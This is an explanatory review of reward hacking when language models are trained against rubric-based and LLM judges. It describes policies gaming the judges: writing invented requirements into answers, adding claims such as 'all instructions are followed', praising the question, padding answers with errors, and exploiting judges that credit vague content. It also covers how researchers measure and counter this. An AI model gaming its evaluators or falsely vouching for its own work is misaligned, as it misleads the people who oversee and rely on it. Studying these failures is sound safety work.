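Liu and colleagues trained another Llama policy with a reasoning judge that compared pairs of answers instead of marking them one at a time. This policy scored 90.8 per cent in creative writing and 86.2 per cent on the technical questions. It wrote extra requirements into its answers and met them, while the rival answer was written without access to them. GPT-4.1 tended to treat them as the user's requirements and mark the rival down for missing them.

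The policies that started from Qwen models did not reach the same level on Arena-Hard-V2, and Liu and colleagues suspect that the starting models explain the difference. With a reasoning judge of only 1.7 billion parameters, scores from gpt-oss-120b eventually fell, though less severely than with its non-reasoning counterpart.

### What agreement with a stronger judge can miss

Before they trained any policies, Liu and colleagues measured how closely the new judges agreed with gpt-oss-120b on 738 ordinary answers. They used Krippendorff's alpha, another measure that allows for chance, on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement. The results gave little warning of what would happen in training:

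| Judge | Agreement with gpt-oss-120b | What happened to the policies' marks from gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, non-reasoning | 87.82 | Fell as training went on |
| 14B, non-reasoning, with rubrics | 89.72 | Fell as training went on |
| 4B, reasoning, without imitating gpt-oss-120b's working | 85.10 | Fell as training went on |
| 4B, reasoning, after imitating its working | 85.94 | Rose to a high level |
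| 8B, reasoning, after imitating its working | 89.34 | Rose to a high level |

The judge with rubrics had the highest agreement in the table. For each instruction, gpt-oss-120b wrote a list of specific points to assess, which the judge used both in training and when marking the policies' answers. The rubrics raised an untrained judge's agreement from 41.73 to 60.90, but they did not stop the reward hacking. This suggests that specific criteria alone are not enough. It does not rule out the method in the ibuprofen example, because this judge read the whole rubric and gave one overall mark instead of deciding each criterion separately.

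Agreement on ordinary answers can be high even if a judge has a serious weakness, because it is an average over whatever answers the test happens to contain. If a share $q$ of the answers exploit the weakness, then

$$\text{agreement} = (1-q)\,a_{\text{ordinary}} + q\,a_{\text{exploiting}}$$

where the two $a$ terms are the judge's rates of agreement on each kind of answer. When $q$ is close to zero, $a_{\text{exploiting}}$ hardly affects the result. Training raises $q$, because it makes the answers that the judge overrates more common.

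Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, describe a model that compared two answers to a question about the name of a park in a picture. One answer correctly said that the picture did not show the name. The other gave an invented name and claimed that it was inscribed on a bench. The model preferred the second answer, although when asked the question directly, it replied that the picture did not show the name.

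To see how common this was, the researchers split a set of comparisons by whether people had preferred the more informative answer, meaning the one with more explanation, facts or detail. People preferred the less informative answer in 32 per cent of the pairs, generally because the other one was wrong. GPT-4o agreed with people in 66.45 per cent of all pairs, but its agreement rate was 59.0 percentage points lower when people preferred the less informative answer than when they preferred the more informative one. These figures imply that it agreed with people about 26 per cent of the time in the first case and about 85 per cent in the second. If the two cases were equally common, its overall agreement would fall to about 56 per cent. If a policy learned to produce only detailed wrong answers, GPT-4o's agreement with people would approach 26 per cent.

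Length explains only part of this preference. When Zou and colleagues made the answers equally long, the gap for GPT-4o shrank from 59.0 points to 44.6. In their remedy, the judge first corrects the candidate answers against the picture, then compares the originals with the corrected version. This reduced the bias by up to 17 per cent and raised accuracy by up to 9.8 per cent, so much of the problem remained.

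A better mix of test answers would not have been enough to catch the invented rules, because gpt-oss-120b accepted them too. If $J$ is the training judge's mark, $G$ is the gold-standard judge's mark and $r_{\text{true}}$ is the answer's real quality, the training judge's total error is

$$J - r_{\text{true}} = (J - G) + (G - r_{\text{true}})$$

Comparing two judges measures only the difference between their scores, $J - G$. This gap grew during training with the non-reasoning judges, so falling marks from gpt-oss-120b exposed the problem. It stayed small with the successful reasoning judges because the error was in $G - r_{\text{true}}$, which comparing the two judges cannot reveal.

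The most likely explanation is that the reasoning judges had copied gpt-oss-120b's weaknesses along with its reasoning, so a policy trained on the copy could find answers that also worked on the original. The two 4B judges support this. They agreed with gpt-oss-120b about equally well on ordinary answers, but only the one that had imitated its reasoning produced policies that gpt-oss-120b rated highly. Copying can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4.1 also accepted the invented rules, so some weaknesses are evidently common to more than one judge. It is less clear how widely judges share them, because GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b both come from OpenAI.

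Liu and colleagues recommend using several judges and training them on the deceptive answers that policies discover. They found the invented rules by reading the answers, and few people would mistake a refusal to discuss good habits for a helpful reply. Reading is a weaker safeguard against the arguments Wen and colleagues collected, because their evaluators read those arguments and often believed them.

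## Specific written criteria as training rewards, 2025

A judge that gives each answer one overall score may weigh facts heavily in one answer and tidy headings in the next, and the developer can't tell from the score which criteria it applied. In 2025 several research groups tried to set the criteria in advance by training policies on lists of criteria written for each prompt. They expected a judge to answer small, specific questions more reliably than a large, vague one. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) adds that such lists can help even when a computer can check the final answer, because a correct answer doesn't show that the reasoning was sound.

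*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of what an overall score can miss. A user asked for a Spanish translation of "Hello how are you doing?" One answer was correct, and the other was a jumble of fragments in several languages. A large judge, Qwen2.5-72B, gave both 100 out of 100. When the judge was instead asked whether the text was in Spanish and whether it was an accurate and complete translation, it gave the correct answer 95 and the jumble 0.

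### Criteria from reference answers

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, prepared rubrics for about 20,000 medical questions and a similar number of science questions. For each question, an OpenAI model read a reference answer and wrote 7 to 20 criteria, labelling each as essential, important, optional or a pitfall. One question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a man with dangerously acidic blood in the first four hours. In the reference answer, a full correction is calculated as 780 milliequivalents, but the recommended starting dose is about 150. The most heavily weighted criteria in the rubric are applying the formula and recommending about 150.

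The researchers trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. They tried having the judge decide each criterion separately, with a weighted formula like the one in the ibuprofen example, but it worked better to have the judge read the whole rubric and give one mark from 1 to 10. This produced relative gains of up to 31 per cent on HealthBench and up to 7 per cent on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, over a mark given without a rubric. A fixed rubric of four general criteria, such as being concise and free of errors, did worse than rubrics written for each question.

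HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health advice, has 5,000 conversations and about 48,000 criteria written by doctors, nearly ten per conversation. A language model marks answers against them. OpenAI built HealthBench for evaluation, where criteria are less exposed to gaming than in a reward because no policy has had thousands of attempts at meeting them. Criteria this detailed seem to help a judge. *RubricRAG* (2026) reports that judges picked the better answer more accurately with human-written criteria specific to the question than with broader ones.

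A high HealthBench score is harder to interpret once a policy has trained on similar rubrics. According to *RubricHub* (2026), a Qwen3 model with 14 billion parameters outscored GPT-5 on HealthBench after training on about 110,000 detailed rubrics. A model that small probably doesn't give better medical advice overall, so the result may partly reflect practice at satisfying rubrics. Gunjal and colleagues' HealthBench result has a further problem, because GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and testing, and some of the 31 per cent gain could come from its biases. Their smaller gain on GPQA-Diamond is better evidence, since that test has correct answers.

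Another of their experiments helps to show where the gains came from. They trained policies on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested them on 1,000 others:

| What the judge had when giving its mark | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| The question and answer only | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric written by doctors | 34.8% |
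| A rubric written by a model from a reference answer | 35.9% |

A reference answer alone added 7.8 points, a rubric alone added 8.1, and the two together added 12.0. Telling the judge what a good answer contains therefore helped, whether or not the information was in a list. Gunjal and colleagues describe even their weakest rubric method as significantly better than using a reference answer, but the scores, 32.0 and 31.7, hardly differ. The judge gave one overall mark in every row of the table, so these results can't show whether checking each criterion separately is worthwhile.

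### Criteria from failed answers

Viswanathan and colleagues did have the judge score each criterion separately. They collected 130,000 instructions from real conversations with chatbots and wanted a checklist for each, made up of objective yes-or-no questions with one requirement apiece. A model asked to write a checklist directly from an instruction risks merely repeating the instruction. So the researchers first had four small models attempt the task, then asked Qwen2.5-72B to list every way an answer could fail. In a check by hand on 50 instructions, these checklists scored 90 for keeping to one requirement per question, against 68 for the direct method. (GPT-4o, which assessed a larger set, saw almost no difference.)

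The judge scored each criterion from 0 to 100, and the researchers averaged 25 such scores to reduce noise. If a requirement was easy to verify exactly, such as using a certain word, they also had a model write a program to check it. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to prefer the higher-scoring of two answers and compared the result with other sources of preferences:

| Source of preferences | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
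|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 77.3 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 42.8 | 36.2 |
| Same judge, no checklist | 75.2 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 44.4 | 33.4 |
| Skywork reward model | 76.0 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 50.3 | 41.5 |
| Same judge, with checklist | 78.6 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 48.4 | 37.1 |

IFEval, InFoBench and FollowBench test whether a model follows detailed instructions. Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval test responses to general requests, and their scores are corrected for style and length respectively. Only the preferences from the checklist improved all five scores. The judge was the same with and without the checklist, so the comparison is good evidence that a checklist can make a judge more useful in training. But the reward model did better on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval, where a good answer may have qualities that nobody thought to list.

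The checklist scores were also less accurate than the Skywork reward model at predicting which of two answers people preferred, but they were better for teaching a policy to follow instructions. As with the reasoning judges that Liu and colleagues trained, agreement on a fixed set of answers poorly predicted the results of training.

### Four ways to make a criterion specific

A developer who wants a more specific criterion has four separate choices. The criterion can be general or particular to the prompt, and it can combine several requirements or contain just one. It can check whether the answer mentions a topic or whether it states a claim correctly. It can also be presence-based, rewarding something the answer contains, or absence-based, requiring the answer to be free of a fault.

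Suppose a man has just started taking lisinopril, a common blood-pressure drug, and asks which side effects to look out for. It can cause a dry cough and, rarely, a dangerous swelling of the face, lips or tongue. A developer starts with the criterion "discusses side effects well" and makes one change at a time:

| Criterion | Poor answer it could credit | Good answer it could miss |
|---|---|---|
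| Discusses side effects well | "Like any medicine, it has side effects, and these vary from person to person." | A two-line warning, if the judge expects a longer discussion |
| Discusses cough and swelling as side effects of lisinopril | One that describes the cough and leaves out the swelling | One that warns of the swelling and of dizziness, but not of the cough |
| Mentions swelling of the face, lips or tongue | "Some swelling of the lips is normal and will pass." | One that warns of "puffiness around the mouth" |
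| Tells him to get emergency help if his face, lips or tongue swells | One that gives this warning, then tells him to double his next dose if he forgets one | One that tells him to get emergency help if he has trouble breathing, without mentioning swelling |
| Does not tell him to stop taking the tablets | A blank reply | One that tells him to stop and get emergency help if his face swells |

A criterion specific to lisinopril gives no credit for a remark that would fit any drug. If a combined criterion is worth 4 points, a strict judge gives 0 to an answer that covers only the cough, while a lenient judge gives it 4. If the criterion is split into two worth 2 points each, both judges give the answer 2. Requiring a correct claim removes the credit for false reassurance about swelling.

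Model-written criteria often seem to stop short of this. *RUBAS* (2026), a study of rubrics for the safety of AI agents, compared a human-revised rubric with versions by three models on 200 training examples. The human-revised rubric was generally stricter, which suggests that people had mainly tightened criteria that were too permissive or not fully specified.

A precise criterion can also reject good answers that don't make the particular claim it demands. A doctor who would start the man with acidic blood on a different cautious dose of bicarbonate would lose the points for one of the most heavily weighted criteria in that rubric, and the error would come from the reference answer rather than the judge.

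Presence-based criteria cannot catch advice to double a dose, just as they cannot catch the invented dose in the ibuprofen example. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes a criterion that rewards advice to consult a healthcare provider before acting. A policy can meet it by adding the same disclaimer to every answer, without assessing the patient's safety. A developer could add a criterion against telling patients to double a dose, but would have to foresee that mistake. "Contains no false medical statements" covers unforeseen mistakes, but the judge has to recognise them, which restores much of its discretion.

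Gunjal and colleagues found that the HealthBench score was 37.2 per cent with or without the pitfall criteria. They suggest that a model writing criteria struggles to predict which mistakes a policy will make. Having the model look at failed answers first, as Viswanathan and colleagues did, might help. The wording of the pitfalls may also have been at fault. Gunjal and colleagues told the model to begin each one with "Does not mention" or "Recommends". A pitfall such as "does not mention the risks of overcorrection" penalises an omission, so it checks the same thing as a criterion that rewards mentioning those risks.

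### Early gaming and the criteria added against it

In their first experiments, Viswanathan and colleagues found that a policy would sometimes game these checklists by writing an overview of the answer instead of the answer itself. They added a requirement to every checklist, with the maximum weight, that the response be direct, contain no excessive or irrelevant material, and have a suitable tone. This requirement is general and combines several conditions, so it breaks the researchers' own rules for a good criterion. They apparently could not solve the problem by adding further specific questions.

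Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, assembled more than 10,000 rubrics for creative writing, emotional conversation and similar tasks. They found that a model could exploit a single rubric, but that adding more rubrics indiscriminately brought only marginal gains. Reward hacking appeared early in training. The researchers examined answers with suspiciously high rewards and wrote a separate test for two habits: praising the user's question in the opening sentence and praising the answer itself. An answer with either habit scored zero, whatever its other merits.

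Huang and colleagues report that training then became more stable and could run for longer. With about 5,000 training examples, the final model's average on seven benchmarks rose from 65.3 to 70.5, though they don't say how much of the gain came from the test. A zero is a strong deterrent, but it also makes mistakes more serious. An excellent answer that opens with "Great question" earns nothing, and flattery in the second sentence falls outside the definition of opening praise.

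Self-praise also appeared in training on practical instructions. For *AdvancedIF*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) had experts write 1,645 test prompts and break each one's instructions into criteria that a judge could check separately. They trained Llama 4 Maverick with model-written rubrics and a reward of 1 if the judge accepted every criterion and 0 otherwise. Maverick soon began adding sentences such as "all instructions are followed" to its responses.

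An all-or-nothing reward should in principle be hard to win by luck. If a judge wrongly accepts each unmet criterion with probability $e$, and its errors are independent, then an answer that fails $m$ criteria wins the reward with probability

$$P(\text{reward}) = e^m$$

If the judge wrongly accepts each unmet criterion with probability $e = 0.1$, and its errors are independent, it will accept three unmet criteria together one time in 1,000. But a claim to have followed all the instructions can influence every decision at once, especially as this judge assessed the whole list in a single reply. If the claim leads the judge to accept every criterion just one time in 20, the reward becomes 50 times more likely. Requiring every criterion to pass also means that good answers can miss the reward. A judge that correctly accepts each met criterion 95 per cent of the time will pass a perfect answer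 to a seven-item rubric only about 70 per cent of the time.

The researchers made two repairs. They trained the judge on people's decisions about individual criteria, which raised its agreement with people from 0.515 to 0.728, where 1 is perfect agreement. They also added two criteria to every rubric, one requiring a clean response without oddities such as lengthy self-evaluation, and the other requiring a complete last sentence.

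In one of their examples, a teacher asked for up to five jokes about numbers for a kindergarten class. Without the new criteria, the policy followed each joke with a note on which instructions it satisfied, vouched for the whole set, revised one joke and repeated everything several times. With the criteria, it wrote only five jokes. The researchers say the criteria fully solved the problem in their experiments, but they support this with examples, not a count of how often self-praise remained.

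In another example, the repairs missed a fault. A parent wanted a party invitation with only five exclamation marks. The policy trained with the original judge wrote that it had used five, then kept rewriting the invitation. The policy trained with the improved judge wrote a clean invitation but used ten. A short program could have counted the marks, and Viswanathan and colleagues' method allows such programs.

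Training still raised the benchmark score, the share of answers that met every criterion, from 51.4 to 58.1 per cent, with a different model, o3-mini, as the judge. Rewarding the policy for each criterion it met gave only 53.6 per cent, but the benchmark favours the all-or-nothing reward because it scores answers the same way.

Training on a rubric does not always make answers longer. *Autorubric* (2026) describes a policy trained on some of AdvancedIF's prompts and expert-written criteria. Its average rubric score on prompts held out from training rose from 0.756 to 0.795, while its answers became 33 per cent shorter. AdvancedIF's instructions often limit length or forbid certain content, so a longer answer has more chances to break one.

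Criteria against self-praise remove only a fault that somebody has already seen, and only if the judge recognises it. More than a year later, *OPD Before RL* (2026) still found that judges could give high scores to answers that claimed to be correct. The researchers marked such answers again, using a judge that was told not to reward the claims alone and had to quote supporting text for each criterion. Others have tried repairing rubrics before training, as in *RubricArmor* (2026), or revising them during training. The examples from 2025 showed that policies exploit specific rubrics, but not how often. Mahmoud and colleagues set out to measure this in 2026.

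### Precise and imprecise accounting standards

Accountants have long argued about whether precise rules prevent manipulation or invite it. Suppose a company must report a lease as debt if the lease covers at least 75 per cent of a machine's useful life. A manager who wants to show less debt can sign a lease for 74 per cent. If the rule instead covers any lease that "in substance" amounts to a purchase, the manager can sign whatever lease is convenient and argue that it isn't really a purchase.

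Nelson, Elliott and Tarpley (2002), in *Evidence from auditors about managers' and auditors' earnings management decisions*, asked 253 auditors at one of the five largest accounting firms about clients they believed had tried to manipulate their reported profits. The auditors described 515 attempts, which the researchers sorted by method, such as how a company recorded expenses or revenue, in a companion paper, *How Are Earnings Managed?* (2003).

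Managers were more likely to structure transactions around a standard if it was precise, like the manager with the 74 per cent lease, and more likely to try to manage earnings without restructuring anything if it was imprecise. Nelson and colleagues also found that auditors were less likely to demand a correction in these two situations. An auditor can't easily object to a lease that satisfies the letter of a rule, or prove that a manager has misread a vague one.

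Precise standards were therefore associated with a different form of manipulation, but the survey can't show whether they reduced the total amount of manipulation. The researchers collected data on attempts, not on all the occasions when a manager could have made one, so they couldn't compare the rates of attempts under precise and imprecise standards. The auditors also relied on memory and their own suspicions, and they couldn't report attempts they hadn't noticed.

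A policy is more like the manager with the lease than the officer with the bicycle, because the manager changes the transaction itself to fit the rule, and a precise criterion likewise encourages a policy to write the sentence it describes. But the 74 per cent lease leaves the company owing much the same money as before, so the lender learns nothing from the lower debt figure. By contrast, a policy that learns to tell a patient to get emergency help when his face swells may do so only for the reward, but the patient still gets the warning he needs.

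## Judge errors and gaps in the rubric measured during training, May 2026

A policy's reward can rise because its answers meet more of the rubric, because the judge wrongly credits more of them, or because the policy has given up some quality that the rubric leaves out. In May 2026 Mahmoud and colleagues reported an experiment designed to separate these causes. They had stronger judges apply the same rubrics to the same answers, which showed where the training judge had been too generous. The stronger judges also compared the trained policy's answers with the original model's without seeing the rubrics, which could reveal faults that no criterion covered.

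The policy was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that Gunjal and colleagues had also used. The researchers trained it on 12,519 medical prompts in one pair of runs and on 19,806 science prompts in another. Each prompt had its own rubric from the RubricHub collection. The runs in each pair differed only in the judge, which was GPT-4o-mini in one and gpt-oss-120b in the other. GPT-4o-mini is less accurate but much cheaper to run, which is partly why developers still use judges like it.

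The reference panel consisted of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, working from the same grading instructions as the training judges. Before training, the researchers compared each judge's decisions with the panel's majority on 1,000 answers per subject:

| Judge and subject | Agreed with the panel | Wrongly accepted a criterion | Wrongly rejected a criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, medicine | 82.9% | 10.3% | 6.8% |
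| GPT-4o-mini, science | 75.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b, medicine | 92.1% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b, science | 92.1% | 5.5% | 2.4% |

Wrongly accepting one criterion in ten matters more when answers meet few criteria, as the original model's did. The panel gave that model's medical answers an average reward of about 0.25, so suppose an answer meets 25 of 100 equally weighted criteria. With GPT-4o-mini's error rates, the judge would miss about 7 of the 25 and accept about 10 that the answer doesn't meet. Of the 28 credits it awarded, 10, or 36 per cent, would be undeserved, before training had given the policy any chance to exploit the judge.

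### The exploitation rate

To measure what training adds, Mahmoud and colleagues looked only at newly credited criteria. They tested the policy on 300 prompts per subject every 25 training steps. A criterion is newly credited if the training judge accepts it at one test and had not accepted it for the same prompt at the test before. The exploitation rate is then

$$\frac{\text{weight of the newly credited criteria that all three panel members reject}}{\text{weight of all newly credited criteria}}$$

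If the judge newly credits ten equally weighted criteria and the panel unanimously rejects four, the rate is 40 per cent. If those four each have a weight of 5 and the other six a weight of 1, the rate is 20/26, or 77 per cent. The measure is conservative because a criterion that only two panel members reject doesn't count as wrong.

| Subject | GPT-4o-mini as judge, first test to last | gpt-oss-120b as judge, range during training |
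|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 39% → 65% | 15–21% |
| Science | 63% → 75% | 19–28% |

With gpt-oss-120b the rate showed no upward trend. With GPT-4o-mini, the medical rate started close to the 36 per cent in the rough calculation above, so much of the initial 39 per cent probably reflects the judge's ordinary mistakes. The later rise of 26 points is the better evidence of exploitation. (The same calculation for science gives about 44 per cent, well below the measured 63, so it is only a rough guide.)

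A rate of 65 per cent doesn't mean that 65 per cent of the whole reward was false. The panel's reward for the medical policy trained with GPT-4o-mini rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450. The policy had learned to meet more of the criteria, but its progress stopped while the reward from GPT-4o-mini kept rising. Some of the rise in the exploitation rate may come from borderline criteria that the judge accepts at one test, rejects at the next and then accepts again. When real progress slows, these reversals make up a larger share of the new credit.

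The problem persisted with larger policies. When the researchers repeated the medical run with GPT-4o-mini and policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the exploitation rate again started near 39 per cent and rose by about 25 percentage points.

HealthBench provided a check that used neither the panel nor the training rubrics. On 1,000 of its conversations, with GPT-4.1 applying the doctors' criteria, the original model scored 0.214. The policy trained with GPT-4o-mini reached 0.293 at step 200 and fell to 0.277 by step 450. The researchers say it lost a quarter of its gain, though the scores they list imply about a fifth. The policy trained with gpt-oss-120b reached 0.319 at step 350 and ended at 0.316. Training with a weak judge therefore still improved the model, but its HealthBench score fell over the last 250 steps, and the training reward didn't show this decline.

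*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) found a similar divergence in a different policy, Qwen3-8B, trained on HealthBench. The policy's reward rose with either GPT-4o-mini or the newer GPT-5.4-mini as the judge, while its scores from a panel of three stronger models fell.

Both experiments depend on their panels. Mahmoud and colleagues compared theirs with medical and science experts on about 3,200 criterion decisions per subject, using a score out of 100 that weights recognising met and unmet criteria equally. The panel members scored 79 to 81, as did gpt-oss-120b, one of the two training judges. The other, GPT-4o-mini, scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science. A developer who saw only these scores might have thought the two training judges almost interchangeable. The answers in this check came from GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, which had not trained against either judge, so the panel's accuracy on answers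 that exploit a judge remains unknown.

The good result for gpt-oss-120b may not hold in longer training either. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, it was the gold-standard judge and accepted invented rules. The policies' scores in that experiment began to rise fast only after 700 to 1,000 steps, while the longest run here ended at about 475. The researchers here also trained only one policy for each combination of judge, subject and model size, so they couldn't measure how much results vary between repeated runs.

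### How judges credit what an answer doesn't contain

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 wrong credits from the four main runs. They had GPT-5.4 describe in one sentence why each mistake had happened, then grouped the descriptions into three types. The examples below are invented, for a hiker who asks what to do about a tick on her leg:

| Criterion | What the answer says | The judge's mistake | Share of wrong credits |
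|---|---|---|---|
| Tells her to grip the tick close to the skin and pull it straight out | "Grip the tick close to the skin with tweezers." | Accepts part of a compound requirement | 36.0% |
| Tells her to see a doctor if a rash spreads from the bite | "Some ticks carry Lyme disease, which can cause a spreading rash." | Treats unstated advice as stated | 34.6% |
| Says that Lyme disease is unlikely if she removes the tick within 24 hours | "Ticks live in long grass and can spread Lyme disease." | Matches the topic instead of the claim | 29.4% |

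The grading instructions told the judge to accept a compound criterion only if the answer met every part, but the judge often accepted answers that didn't. A developer could prevent most of these mistakes by splitting the criterion, which is one of the ways Viswanathan and colleagues made their checklists specific. Splitting wouldn't help with the other two rows, where each criterion already asks for one particular thing and the judge credits an answer that doesn't contain it.

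GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes as gpt-oss-120b, but both judges made nearly the same mix of them, in both subjects and throughout training. The researchers infer that the mistakes reflect a general difficulty in checking answers against rubrics. That seems plausible, though one language model described the cases and another sorted them, so some of the similarity could come from how those models describe errors. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of work on faulty judges, also finds that rubric judges fail mostly by accepting too much. It cites a test in which 18 judges scored between 56 and 85 per cent for accuracy on the harder half of a set of disputed criteria, where guessing would score 50.

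Fan and Yoon tested whether a judge's credit depends on the required content. They took 1,000 answers that had earned credit for a particular criterion during training. GPT-5.5 removed everything that met the criterion from each answer and left the general statements in place. GPT-4o-mini still credited 82.0 per cent of the edited answers, and GPT-5.4-mini credited 69.8 per cent. As a control, GPT-5.5 instead removed general statements and kept the required content. GPT-4o-mini then credited 93.1 per cent, and GPT-5.4-mini credited 95.0 per cent.

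For GPT-4o-mini, deleting the content the criterion asked for lowered credit by only 11 points more than deleting something irrelevant. The newer judge was more sensitive to the deletion but still credited over two-thirds of the answers. These figures assume that GPT-5.5 removed all the required content, and a leftover hint could justify some of the credit. In one real case that Fan and Yoon describe, a patient asked how often to have check-ups after a stent operation. The rubric required the policy to ask where the patient lived. The answer said only that guidelines differ between regions, and the judge credited it with asking.

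Wang and colleagues object that this kind of research documents the mistakes without explaining what causes them. Knowing that a judge accepts half-met criteria isn't enough for a developer to predict which half-met answers a policy will learn to write, or how soon.

### A warning from the policy's own probabilities

Putting every criterion to three frontier models at every test is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues found a cheaper warning sign that requires no judge. They showed the policy the rubric, had it write ten answers to each prompt, and calculated how probable those answers were with the rubric in view and without it:

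$$\Delta = \text{average of } \big[\log p(\text{answer} \mid \text{prompt}) - \log p(\text{answer} \mid \text{prompt, rubric})\big]$$

They averaged the logarithms over the tokens of each answer so that long answers didn't count for more. $\Delta$ is normally negative and moves towards zero as the policy becomes more likely to write, without the rubric, what it would write if given the rubric.

Within each run, $\Delta$ tracked the panel's reward closely, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, $\Delta$ peaked partway through training and then stalled or reversed, while the training reward gave no sign that training should stop. A developer could therefore have used $\Delta$ to stop near the best point without running a panel. However, $\Delta$ measures how close the policy has come to writing what the rubric asks for, so there is little reason to expect it to reveal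 a fault that the rubric leaves out.

In the same test, the panel gave the original model's answers a reward of 0.75 when the model could see the medical rubrics. This was about twice the highest reward in the GPT-4o-mini run, where the model could not see the rubric. The original model could already produce much of the required content and mainly needed to be told what that content was.

### Faults that the rubric leaves out

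In the medical run with gpt-oss-120b as the judge, the training reward and the panel's reward rose together, so a developer checking for judge errors would have been fairly satisfied. The panel then compared the trained policy's answers with the original model's on 500 prompts. It preferred the trained policy on 85.8 per cent of prompts when it had the rubrics, but the same three models preferred the original on 78.4 per cent when they did not.

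The judges working without the rubrics also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities:

| Quality | Original model | After training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Concision | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The average answer had grown from 2,086 characters to 5,778. All three judges found that completeness had improved and that overall quality had declined.

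A more accurate judge can't prevent this by itself, any more than it could penalise the invented dose in the ibuprofen example. If answer A meets all three of the hiker's criteria, and answer B contains the same sentences but first suggests burning the tick with a match, then

$$g_k(A) = g_k(B) \text{ for every criterion } k \quad\Longrightarrow\quad R(A) = R(B)$$

A perfect judge gives both answers full marks.

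The gap also rewards longer answers. If the rubric has no penalty for errors or padding, an extra paragraph with a one in ten chance of meeting another criterion raises the expected reward. The policy isn't given the criteria, so its expected reward rises when it covers anything that might be among them.

A better judge reduced the damage. In medicine, overall quality fell by about 2.3 points after training with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, but by about 1 point with gpt-oss-120b. In science, the falls were 1.7 and 0.3 points. Even in the mildest case, the science run with gpt-oss-120b, the trained policy won only 37.6 per cent of comparisons made without a rubric. Judge errors and rubric gaps evidently overlap as sources of reward hacking, because a judge that credits vague remarks also rewards a policy for adding more of them.

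Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution*, counted such failures across medicine, law, finance and science. They collected 12,147 cases in which the answer with the higher rubric score lost to a lower-scoring one when a model compared them without the rubric. Another model sorted the cases by cause:

- In a third of them, the answer contained wrong or unsafe content that no criterion penalised. One report on entering a new market treated the whole market as the firm's own revenue, and still scored 0.68 against 0.32 for the better answer.
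- In 29 per cent, the score depended on how the judge read an ambiguous criterion.
- In 14 per cent, the rubric itself was wrong, out of date or tied to one of several defensible conventions.

In each field, at most 1 per cent of cases involved useful content that the rubric had failed to require, so adding more required content would have done almost nothing. Clearer wording could help with a large minority of these failures, and in medicine ambiguity was the most common cause, at 35 per cent. A language model wrote all these rubrics during training, so the shares may differ for rubrics written by doctors or lawyers.

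### The balance between presence and absence

The medical rubrics in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment consisted mostly of things to include. A language model sorted 12,956 criteria from 500 prompts by what each one asked the judge to check:

| What the criterion checks | Share of weight | Met by the original model | Met after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| States a specific claim | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
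| Lists required items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| Style and communication | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| Gives a safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Mentions a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| Avoids particular content or conduct | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |
| Makes no false statements | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |

The first five rows are presence-based and account for 90.2 per cent of the weight. The last two are absence-based and account for 8.6 per cent, and the remainder fits neither group. During training, the share of presence-based criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6 to 42.5 per cent, while the share of absence-based criteria it met fell from 51.6 to 49.6 per cent.

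Nearly half the weight was on specific claims, so these rubrics were not especially vague. The policy gained most on safety disclaimers, which can be added to almost any answer. Within factual content, it gained least on specific claims, which require knowledge of the case. Specific criteria seem to have been harder to satisfy with little effort, but they didn't stop the policy from surrounding the required claims with errors and padding.

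The few absence-based criteria may also have been weaker than their weights suggest. The judge answers yes or no, so an answer loses all the credit for "makes no false statements" with its first false statement, and further ones do not lower its score on that criterion. The original model's answers earned only 36.2 per cent of the credit for this kind of criterion, so many of them could commit further violations without losing more credit.

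The evidence that the imbalance caused the decline is only correlational. As answers to the same prompts met more presence-based criteria over training, they tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53), make more factual claims (0.44) and contain more false ones (0.20). The share of claims that were false hardly varied with how many of these criteria the answers met (−0.01), so the longer answers seem to have contained more errors mainly because they made more claims. Training could have lengthened the answers for some other reason, and the added length could have led them to meet more criteria.

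HealthBench's rubrics are better balanced, with 76.1 per cent of the weight on presence and 22.5 per cent on absence. On its prompts, the average overall rating without a rubric fell by only 0.24, and the trained policy won on 311 of the 718 prompts where both kinds of comparison produced a winner. The researchers consider these smaller effects consistent with the better balance, but it can't explain the milder ratings, because the judges in that comparison never saw HealthBench's rubrics and the policy hadn't trained on them. The kind of question may matter more, since answers grew to only 3,444 characters on HealthBench's prompts, compared with 5,778 on the RubricHub prompts.

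### An experiment with penalties

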